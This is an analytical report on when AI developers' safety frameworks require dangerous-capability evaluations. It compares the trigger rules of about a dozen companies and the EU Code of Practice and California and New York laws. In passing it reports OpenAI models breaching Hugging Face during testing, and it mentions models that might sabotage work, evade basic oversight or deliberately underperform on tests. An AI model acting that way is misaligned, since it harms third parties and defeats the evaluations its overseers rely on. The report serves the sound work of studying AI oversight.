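The rule may never have applied to any Naver model. Naver set no evaluation cycle for hyperscale systems, and in the same document it calls its own Korean language model "hyperscale". Its definition of "Hyper-scale AI systems" doesn't make clear whether that model was one of them.

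Naver dropped both figures in its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July. It now assesses services, such as a shopping agent, rather than models. A service needs an impact assessment before launch if it could seriously affect people and operates in an area that South Korea's AI Basic Act treats as high-impact. Naver continues to evaluate such services after launch. For other services, it chooses safeguards to suit the context. It also describes "ongoing" safety evaluations for services in general, but sets no interval for them.

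Naver no longer names loss of control or biochemical weapons, the two main dangers in its 2024 text. It now groups risks by whether they threaten life and physical safety, economic value or fair treatment. Weapons could still come under physical safety, but the evaluations Naver describes check whether a service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output, rather than whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

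Naver explains at some length that it changed its approach because it combines its own models with outside ones and because the same model can carry different risks in different services. It does not mention that it dropped the three-month interval and the sixfold multiple. It also calls the old framework "Beta", a label that does not appear in the post that introduced it (Naver, 2024). Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reported a move from a performance-based standard to one that considers context, use and impact, but did not mention the dropped deadline either.

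Naver is at least using the new process. Lee reports that it reviewed the safety of AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June, at every stage from design to launch.

### G42, Cohere and NVIDIA

G42 promises evaluations throughout a model's life to check whether it is nearing a threshold for biological threats or cyberattacks, but names no event or interval that would prompt one. G42 starts with a screening assessment on open and in-house benchmarks and moves to in-depth tests if it can't rule out a dangerous ability. It may test a model in the language the model was built for, such as Arabic or Hindi, which an English benchmark would not cover.

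Unlike the others, G42 can rely on evaluations of another company's model. If its own model scores lower on the relevant open benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be "definitively below" the threshold, G42 presumes that its model is below it too. For example, if another developer's model scores 60% on an open set of biology questions and in-depth testing clears it, a G42 model that scores 55% would need no in-depth biology tests.

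This saves a smaller company a great deal of money, and a model that is weaker in every relevant way is probably safer. But the other developer tested its model against its own threshold, with its own tools, and perhaps a year earlier. The presumption will probably also become harder to use as models improve. Developers have begun to rate their best models as high risk, as Meta did with Muse Spark for chemical and biological weapons. G42 can't use such a model as its comparison, so it would have to test more of its stronger models itself.

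Cohere has no explicit rule on when to evaluate, but its chief scientist decides after final evaluations whether a product is ready for customers. This amounts to a release trigger for every product, whereas Amazon's covers only new frontier models and major updates. However, Cohere tests for a much narrower range of dangers. According to METR, it looks for malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory output and insecure code, and it sets no capability thresholds. If none of its tests covers biological weapons, testing before every release does little to protect against them.

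NVIDIA rates a model's risk by its capabilities, its intended use and its degree of autonomy. METR quotes no rule that a change in any of the three triggers an evaluation, though that would be the obvious trigger. NVIDIA interviews its engineers for early signs of risk, which is a good idea because the people training a model may notice a new ability before it shows up in benchmark results. It refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't specify when it would check whether a pause is needed.

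### Do these companies need a different trigger?

Some of these companies have good reasons not to copy the largest laboratories. One reason is that their models may be weaker than those attackers can already get elsewhere. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for such developers, therefore recommends low-cost evaluations while a company's models are substantially behind the most advanced or hazardous ones, and more thorough evaluations once they are not. The company must therefore check whether it is still behind. Magic uses a number for this check, and G42 uses a comparison.

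When a company adapts another developer's model, the original developer has often tested the base model already, so the risk the company adds comes from extra training, new tools and new users. It makes sense for the company to assess the finished service, as Naver now does, because a service includes its tools and any combination of models.

Naver's framework doesn't mention replacing the model inside an existing service. If Naver put a much stronger outside model into its shopping agent, the agent's purpose and audience would stay the same, so it would probably keep the same risk level unless someone at Naver judged that its impact had grown. Naver also trains its own models, which no other developer has tested.

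Selling to businesses is the weakest reason. Cohere knows its customers and can restrict them by contract, which may explain why it worries less about strangers misusing its models. But business customers connect a model to their own data and software, and these changes make an old assessment unreliable. Cohere says customers "may have additional tests" and offers to support them, but this requires neither side to test again after the customer changes the system. Cohere could require a new check when a customer adds certain tools or fine-tunes a model on sensitive data.

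All this justifies cheaper tests and different events. It doesn't justify leaving out the event, as NVIDIA does.

### How METR compared the twelve frameworks

In 2024 METR identified the elements shared by the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2025 it checked nine newer frameworks for the same elements, quoting the passages it relied on, and it repeated the comparison that December. The criteria therefore come from the largest laboratories, and Cohere's implied release check doesn't meet them.

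One of the elements is the timing of evaluations, which METR defines as "concrete timelines" for when and how often a company must test. METR found this element in nine of the twelve frameworks in both its March and December editions, but the December list added Meta and dropped xAI. Cohere and NVIDIA were on neither list. The removal of xAI fits its August 2025 revision, which dropped the sentence about testing before deployment. Meta's addition is harder to explain because its framework still had the same version number. METR may have read the text more generously.

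METR's reading was generous in other cases too. Of the nine passages it quoted in December, only those from Anthropic, Microsoft, Naver and Magic contain a number, and Naver removed its figures seven months later. Amazon's "ongoing basis" and G42's "throughout the model lifecycle" are hardly concrete timelines.

These companies could improve their triggers by borrowing from one another. For example, Magic's halt when tests are missing would combine well with Naver's old quarterly interval, and neither would need new research. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework that combined every leading practice already in use among the twelve companies would score 54% on their criteria, three times the current median.

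### Signatories without a framework

In December 2025, METR still listed six signatories as having no framework. They are Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI).

The same six were already missing from METR's March 2025 copy, as was NVIDIA, whose framework METR had not yet added. So no signatory published its first framework between the two dates, although the deadline had passed in February. It is unclear whether any of the six has published one in 2026, or whether Magic, G42, Cohere or NVIDIA has revised its framework since December 2025.

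A company without a framework may still test its models before release, and some may publish the results. But beyond the Seoul text, it has made no public promise about when it will test again.

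## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: from compute multiples to judgement

METR took its criteria from the early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those frameworks set a multiple of training compute at which the company was to test its models again. Most later frameworks have no such multiple, and none of the three companies still uses one. Anthropic has replaced it with a regular report, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide case by case whether a model has changed enough to need another assessment.

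### The old multiples

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a full assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to cover gains from post-training. By version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the interval was six months and a screening assessment came first. Staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a full assessment, meaning that its effective compute had risen fourfold or that six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If neither was true, the policy required no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order a full assessment.

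OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a lower multiple, calling for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Naver's 2024 framework used the same two figures.

To see how the rules worked, suppose the last model a company assessed took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The new model takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but uses a better algorithm that gets the same result from half the operations. Its effective compute is therefore 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, four times that of the last model.

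| Rule | Multiple of effective compute | Point at which the new run reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, halfway through |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | 4 | 6 × 10^25 FLOP, at the end |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 | 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which this run never reaches |

Google DeepMind would still have assessed the model after three months of fine-tuning. A company that counted only raw operations would have measured a doubling and missed half of the change on a logarithmic scale.

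The rules were less exact than they look, because researchers can't measure an algorithm's efficiency directly. They estimate it by comparing test results, and different tests give different answers. If a run uses twice as many operations, and its new algorithm halves the operations needed to reach a given score on general reasoning but saves only a third on hacking problems, the run is a fourfold increase on the first measure and a threefold increase on the second (2 × 1.5 = 3). Anthropic tied its multiple to automated tests "in risk-relevant domains", so its staff had to choose the tests before they could calculate the number.

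### Anthropic: a report every three to six months

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the main trigger is elapsed time, and the company "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". Each report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either by sabotaging important work or by automating AI research. Reports automatically include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

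For each model, Anthropic must report evaluation results, the safeguards in place and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. As with Meta's preparedness reports, Anthropic must run tests to publish, but it doesn't commit to particular tests or to repeating them for every report.

Two events require a separate analysis between reports:

1. Anthropic releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
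2. Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

The 30 days run from the determination, not from the day staff start using the model. Anthropic doesn't define "significantly" in either case. It changed the rule on separate analyses in May, but its change log records only that the update "refines" the approach.

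Anthropic no longer explicitly requires itself to assess each new model before release. In practice, it publishes a system card when it releases a model, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions based on risk assessments. But Anthropic must publish a separate analysis only for models it judges to be significantly more capable. It can cover other models in the next Risk Report.

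That wait can be longer than six months, because each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a report covers the models available on 1 January and comes out on 31 January. It leaves out a model released on 2 January, and the next report may appear as late as 31 July, almost seven months after the model's release. Anthropic introduced the 30-day gap in July so that its staff would not have to add very recent changes to a report at short notice. This is a reasonable aim, but the gap is most likely to leave out the newest models.

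Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide how to proceed with development and deployment. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose the same risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. The other companies' rules on timing come with less scrutiny from outside management.

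Anthropic no longer uses effective compute to decide when to test a model, but its policy still uses the measure as an illustration when judging how dangerous the pace of research has become. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as crossed if, among other conditions, AI progress runs at double its normal rate. If a normal year brings three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of such growth in one year would be an 81-fold rise (9 × 9).

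### OpenAI: a plausible chance of reaching a threshold

The trigger in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) depends on a forecast. OpenAI must apply the framework when a new or changed deployment has a "plausible chance" of crossing a capability threshold, unless it has already dealt with the risks in a Safeguards Report, its written case that the safeguards are good enough. The thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "High" threshold for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm and a "Critical" threshold for models that create a new kind of threat.

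OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments, which METR quotes in full:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- any agent, including a significant one used only by staff, that substantially advances the frontier
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as fine-tuning, published weights or major new features, if it makes an earlier report out of date
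- small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's answers) that turn out to be significantly more capable than expected

This list covers much more than new weights. Tools that turn a released model into an effective hacking agent could fall under the second or third example, even though the model hasn't changed.

The weakness is that someone has to judge what is plausible before testing. The fourth example shows this most clearly, because OpenAI can find that a small update is unexpectedly capable only if it has already measured the update. If a team expects little of an update and doesn't measure much, nothing triggers the full assessment. The old doubling rule avoided this problem for large training runs, because the company knew how much compute it had used regardless of what it expected of the model.

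The reference to existing Safeguards Reports also narrows the trigger. Once OpenAI has safeguards for a model rated High in biology, an update that is better at biology but has no plausible chance of reaching Critical may need no new assessment. This resembles Meta's rule that a model keeps its rating after small changes. OpenAI's version is safer in one respect, because it relies on safeguards that OpenAI has already examined, whereas a Meta model rated moderate may have no safeguards against the relevant danger. But a filter that was strong enough for the old model may be too weak for the new one, because anyone who gets past it will receive better answers.

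When OpenAI's framework applies, testers try to measure the most that a realistic attacker could get from the model. They use its strongest settings, the best tools available and a version that almost never refuses. This avoids a problem with Amazon's tests of Nova Premier, which ran with filters active. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the process.

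OpenAI's framework is hardest to apply to a model still in development. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards during training, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, but the framework covers a partly trained model only if OpenAI's forecasts justify selecting it. OpenAI therefore has to predict what a test would find to know that it should run the test.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, after further tests,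 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical, the first time the company had given any model that rating.

OpenAI assessed Astra before releasing it and acted on an early result, as the framework intends. The Hugging Face breach is less reassuring, because the models caused harm while OpenAI was testing them. An assessment meant to clear a model for deployment can come too late if the model is dangerous during testing.

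OpenAI responded by starting to rewrite the framework, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The September rating still referred to the existing framework. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the new one. If it hasn't, the April 2025 text remains in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it meets new laws, which kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

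OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, is the best guide to what may replace it. OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, use by staff, and release to outsiders. It evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next. The review before staff use is an important addition because it doesn't depend on anyone forecasting that the model will reach a threshold.

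The stages are less useful for a model that OpenAI has already released, because the model stays in the final stage, with no further boundary to cross, when the company adds a tool or a round of post-training. The Safety Advisory Group's role is also loosely defined, because the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* pointed out in August that the larger test is whether OpenAI makes its emergency measures permanent in the next framework.

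### Google DeepMind: two conditions for later versions

Google DeepMind separates a model's first release from its later versions. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, was still the newest on the company's list in July. It covers models whose general abilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models. Comparing models with Google's own range has an advantage over the Seoul wording, because Google's best model remains covered even if other developers move ahead.

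Google DeepMind conducts a "critical capability assessment" before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. In this full assessment, it examines how close the model is to the company's thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the combined area of AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). The company can skip it for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the risk.

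For later versions, the process has two steps. When a post-training run ends, staff check the new version's general abilities, using benchmark scores and facts such as its size and the kinds of input it takes. They then decide whether it needs another full assessment. It does only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
2. Google DeepMind believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

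Google always compares a model with the last version that had a full assessment. If a model scored 50% on a reasoning test at its last full assessment, and three updates have since raised its score to 55%, 60% and 65%, the third update counts as a gain of 15 points instead of 5. Meta lacks this safeguard for capabilities.

The second condition is new. Under the 2025 text, which METR quotes, meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance were enough to require another assessment. Now a version could perform much better and still not need one, if Google DeepMind sees no threat to its earlier reasoning. The change log lists only "more detail on our risk management process". The revision also widened the rule by removing an end point. The old duty to reassess ended when Google deployed a more capable model, so an older model that customers still use may now remain covered.

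The second condition is useful because it avoids unnecessary full assessments when a model has improved materially without becoming more dangerous, for example by getting much better at translating poetry. However, staff must decide whether a gain matters for weapons or hacking before they run the full tests. They can use shorter versions of those tests to find out, but the framework makes this optional. Requiring the shorter tests would keep the benefit of the condition and add little work.

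Google DeepMind's framework also covers scaffolding less well than training. Its testers try to include suitable tools and extra computing time, so they may anticipate some of what developers will later build around the model. But the routine check follows a post-training run, so it is unclear whether anyone has to check an unchanged model when Google gives it new tools.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its most serious capability levels as an early warning. A model that crosses one may reach the level itself before the next full assessment. Under the old rule, the margin had to allow for sixfold growth between tests. Without a fixed interval, the company has to judge how wide the margin should be, and it "may" test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company can even raise the threshold, provided that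 it judges the risks acceptable and the model still far from the dangerous level. That makes sense if the original threshold was too low, but it also lets the company move the threshold instead of acting on the warning.

One Google DeepMind rule doesn't depend on a new version. If a model becomes able to understand its situation and get around basic oversight, the company "will" periodically assess the remaining risk, including from sensitive internal uses. It doesn't say how often.

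Google DeepMind leaves the decisions to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but called the governance section thin and criticised the continued reliance on internal judgement. Anthropic's policy is clearer here because it identifies the two people answerable for a decision.

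| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All public models, and internal ones that add significant risk | Deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Models near or above the rest of Google's range |
| Event | Three to six months since the last report, or a significantly more capable or risky model | New model or agent, changed conditions of use, or an unexpected gain | First external release, or a later version that meets both conditions |
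| Assessment | Risk Report, or an analysis of one model | Tests of the most an attacker could extract | Critical capability assessment |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An unnamed governance function |
| Fixed number | Six months at most between reports | None | None |

### The case for fixed numbers

The main argument for a numerical trigger is that someone other than the company's managers can check it. For example, in a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. This delay could be identified because the policy set a fixed interval. With a trigger such as "significantly more capable", an auditor can confirm that somebody made a judgement but has no agreed standard for calling it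 wrong.

This argument is much stronger for dates than for compute, because outsiders can't calculate a model's effective compute without the developer's research results. A compute multiple is mainly useful to people with access, such as the third party that Anthropic commissions about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures.

Numbers also make it harder to give way to commercial pressure. A product manager who wants to launch can argue, and may honestly believe, that a gain isn't material, but can't deny that six months have passed. Anthropic recognises this effect in another part of its policy, where it counts the pressure to finish difficult safety work on time among the policy's past successes and sets public goals for safety research to recreate that pressure.

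A weakness of fixed numbers is that the companies can change them. Anthropic disclosed that it had missed its three-month interval by three days, and after the miss it doubled the interval. The fixed number worked as a check because it made the miss clear, but it did little to bind the company. Even so, anyone can see a change from three months to six, while a company can interpret "material" more loosely from one year to the next without changing the text.

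*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument for honesty is persuasive for promises that a company can't realistically keep alone, such as halting development while its rivals continue. It is less persuasive for a testing interval, because a company that finds three months too short can choose six, or a year as xAI did.

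### The case against them

Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because the three-month cycle made its teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's ability, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic considered the risk of seriously underestimating a model's ability low, but rushed tests can make a model look safer than it is, so testing more often doesn't always improve safety.

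That objection applies to frequent full assessments, not to frequent checks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, estimates that developers can compare a new model with an older one on mostly automated benchmarks within days. It estimates that in-depth tests of particular dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if they reveal a problem. Trials that simulate an attack with human participants require far more resources and may not be feasible for every model. A company could therefore run the quick comparison on a fixed schedule and save the more demanding tests for models that need them, as Anthropic's 2025 rule allowed and Microsoft's six-monthly screening still requires.

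The more serious objection is that compute predicts ability poorly. Anthropic's original schedule required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Each round was meant to show that a model would stay below the danger line even with six times the effective compute, so a model that passed should not have crossed the line before the next test. But in one area, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish this safety buffer, and its methods could not predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead, so the fourfold interval did not guarantee that Anthropic would test a model again before it crossed the line.

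Anthropic dropped the requirement for a precise buffer in 2024 and kept the fourfold interval until 2026. Setting a precise buffer is difficult, which is a good reason to distrust any particular multiple but a weak argument for having no interval at all. If researchers can't tell how far a model is from a dangerous ability, they have more reason to test it often.

The Forum's report partly supports both sides. It acknowledges that developers can't yet reliably predict how a better benchmark score will translate into real-world ability. But a sharp departure from the usual pattern between model generations is still informative, even if nobody can say exactly what it means. Similarly, a fourfold increase in compute is a sensible point at which to evaluate a model, even though the increase doesn't show what the model can do.

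A multiple of training compute will also miss many gains from post-training and scaffolding. Anthropic and Google DeepMind knew this from the start, so both paired the multiple with a period of months. Anthropic explained in its 2025 policy that it used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of these improvements. Time is a crude substitute, but a time-based trigger takes effect whether the latest gain came from a larger run, a better agent loop or something the company hasn't noticed.

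Anthropic has also argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. That is a good reason to let testers choose their methods, but a company can do so and still set the date of an assessment in advance.

Judgement can also take account of factors that a compute multiple misses. According to the Frontier Model Forum's report, developers may exempt models below a certain amount of compute from dangerous-capability assessments, unless a model has a speciality such as biological sequence data. Above that floor, their research and testing teams consider whether the model will be a flagship product, what kinds of input it takes, and whether it uses major improvements in algorithms. The report suggests that an unexpectedly low score may also call for more testing, even though a rule based only on growth would treat the model as safe, because the test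 could be faulty or the model could be deliberately underperforming.

A company can combine a number with judgement by using the number to fix the latest date for a test and letting its staff bring the test forward, as Anthropic did when it gave its Responsible Scaling Officer the power to order an early assessment. The companies had good reasons to give up compute multiples, which were hard to measure and had safety margins they couldn't prove. But the reasons they have given don't justify OpenAI and Google DeepMind setting no maximum interval between tests of released models, since setting one would need no research into effective compute.

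Whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research becomes harder to judge as models improve. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but described ruling this out as increasingly difficult and dependent on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Applying that trigger still required judgement, but the comparison was with a named model, so the standard could not rise with each release.

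### Against Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The three companies are more specific than the other four about models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of identifying a riskier internal model, OpenAI counts significant internal agents as covered deployments, and Google DeepMind reviews sensitive internal uses of models that might evade oversight. Amazon has no separate rule for internal use, and xAI makes a new evaluation optional when it builds a model into its own systems. Meta comes closest, promising to regularly assess the risks of staff use.

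Anthropic must report on all its public models within six months of the last report, even if it believes that nothing has changed. This schedule also has no equivalent among the four. Microsoft screens covered models every six months, but it isn't clear that it must publish the scores. xAI must carry out a full assessment each year but has no deadline for releasing the results. Meta publishes reports after certain changes, but doesn't have to if it judges that none has occurred.

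Google DeepMind is the only one of the seven companies that measures the capabilities of every later version of a model against the last version it fully assessed. Meta uses a fixed starting point only for compute, and its reference class consists of similar models rather than the model's own earlier versions.

The four companies have moved in the other direction and now use more numbers. Meta's framework applies at 10^26 FLOP, and a score of 75% on its first cyber tests triggers harder ones. Microsoft dropped its own 10^26 FLOP threshold but takes its limits from the law and sets a one-third rule for fine-tuning. xAI sets a yearly deadline for a full assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced compute multiples to the field, but none of their triggers now includes a compute figure.

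Meta and Microsoft are also more explicit about tools than the other three companies. Meta lists scaffolding and code execution as reasons for a new report, and Microsoft's repeat screening is meant to measure gains from tooling. OpenAI's "significant new features" probably includes tools, but Google DeepMind's routine check follows training, and Anthropic relies on its general test of whether a model has become significantly more capable.

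Amazon has the clearest rule on timing. It must re-evaluate a deployed model before a major update, though it defines "major" loosely. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but for a smaller improvement its policy allows the Risk Report to come months after customers start using the model.

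## EU and US state rules and their effect on the frameworks

A company can change its own framework at any time, but since August 2025 the law has limited what it can leave out. The EU AI Act affects when companies must test, because it requires developers of the most capable models to keep assessing and reducing severe risks for as long as a model exists. The California and New York laws mainly regulate what developers publish, so they affect when companies must report.

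### When the Code of Practice calls for an assessment

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a testing schedule, which the Act itself does not. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models.

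Measure 1.2 describes a full assessment in four steps. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this "at least before placing the model on the market", and again whenever certain conditions in Measure 7.6 hold. It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still valid, so a repeat can take much less work than the original.

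Measure 1.2 requires companies to run "lighter-touch" evaluations between full assessments, such as automated tests, at trigger points that the companies define. It suggests basing the trigger points on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, the compute used to run the model, or the model's "affordances", which include its tools. Under Measure 1.1, a company's framework must describe and justify these trigger points.

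Measure 7.6 concerns the Model Report, in which a company explains to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

1. A condition that the company itself listed in the report as one that would invalidate its reasoning has come about.
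2. The model's abilities, tendencies or affordances change materially, for instance through post-training, new tools or more compute per answer.
3. The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, changes materially.
4. A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
5. Other developments, such as much better testing methods, suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

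Each of these updates requires a full assessment. If the company's own change to the model causes the update, the company must finish both the assessment and the report before customers get the change. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time".

The word "materially" leaves the company some discretion here too, but the lighter evaluations should give it evidence for that judgment. Meta's rule on inherited ratings provides no such evidence. A company that skips the lighter evaluations can't easily claim that it had no grounds for concern.

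The Code also requires a company to send the AI Office an updated report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. A model is exempt if it hasn't changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk.

Appendix 2 defines that last category. The company compares the model with a reference model that has had a full assessment or was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The company may disregard minor gains. If the model qualifies, the company is also exempt from some duties to give outside evaluators access and to publish summaries, but it must still complete the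 full assessment before release.

Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, calls this a "pretty broad ranging clause" in his talk *The EU Code of Practice*. The clause is stricter than G42's rule on borrowed evaluations, because the company must know the reference model's architecture and safeguards as well as its benchmark scores. Small gains can still add up over successive models, because the Code doesn't require a company to compare each new model with the first. If a model scores 60% on a biology benchmark and its successor 62%, the company might treat the gain as minor. Once the successor has had its own assessment, it can serve as the reference for a third model that scores 64%.

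### Which models the laws cover

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but it can't use the model's safeguards as evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

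The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They largely settle how to count the compute used for reinforcement learning, which Microsoft's framework leaves open. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even if they discard most of that data. The natural reading is that compute used for a model's attempts at training tasks during reinforcement learning counts too.

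Which chips count toward the total could decide whether the Act covers MAI-Thinking-1. By the earlier estimate, its largest reinforcement learning job would take the total past 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks if every chip counts, or in about three months if only the chips that updated the weights count. The guidelines also accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a company could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took slightly more than 10^25.

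The Code's drafters doubted that the 10^25 FLOP threshold would keep working. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They considered the threshold potentially appropriate when the Act passed because few models exceeded it then.

For updates, the guidelines' broad definition of a model matters more than the compute threshold. A model begins with its large pre-training run, and any later changes by its developer, before or after release, are part of the same model. Under this definition, Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI describes as a fine-tuned Grok 4.5, is a later stage of Grok 4.5. This makes the distinction between a new model and an update less important than in xAI's framework. A new model needs a full assessment before release, and so does an update that materially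 undermines the earlier justification.

A company that significantly modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties. The Commission's indicative test for a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered if post-training added 1.5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. Most of the duties discussed here apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

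| | EU AI Act, Code and guidelines | California |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP, which the developer can contest | 10^26 FLOP |
| Developer's own update | Same model; new assessment if the change is material enough | New report if the model is "substantially modified" |
| Another company's modification | New provider above a third of the original compute | No separate fraction |
| Main timing rule | Assess before release | Publish a report by the time of release |

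California's law doesn't define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. It also lets each developer's framework set which tests must come before the report.

The publication rule is stricter than the companies' own rules. Meta's first Muse Spark report and xAI's Grok 4.5 card are both dated after the models' releases. If those models were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the required information had to be public by release day, in those documents or elsewhere.

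New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, including the same compute threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. The RAISE Act is unlikely to change when companies test their models.

### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all three chapters of the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, according to a July 2025 report by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

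Mistral AI also signed in full, although METR still listed it as having no safety framework that December. If Mistral offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must write a framework and give it to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires a public summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so a framework could exist without outsiders knowing.

### xAI's trigger points beside the Code's wording

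xAI cites the Code in footnotes to its June 2026 framework and follows its wording closely in places. The four trigger points all have counterparts in Measure 7.6.

| xAI's trigger point | Counterpart in Measure 7.6 | What xAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| "the release of an updated model" | A deliberate change that undermines the justification | No duty to finish testing before release |
| "a serious incident" | Serious incidents and near misses, with this model or a similar one | Left out near misses and similar models |
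| Use or integration "into xAI's systems" that materially increases risk | Material change in use or in integration into any AI system | Covers only xAI's systems, and only increases in risk |
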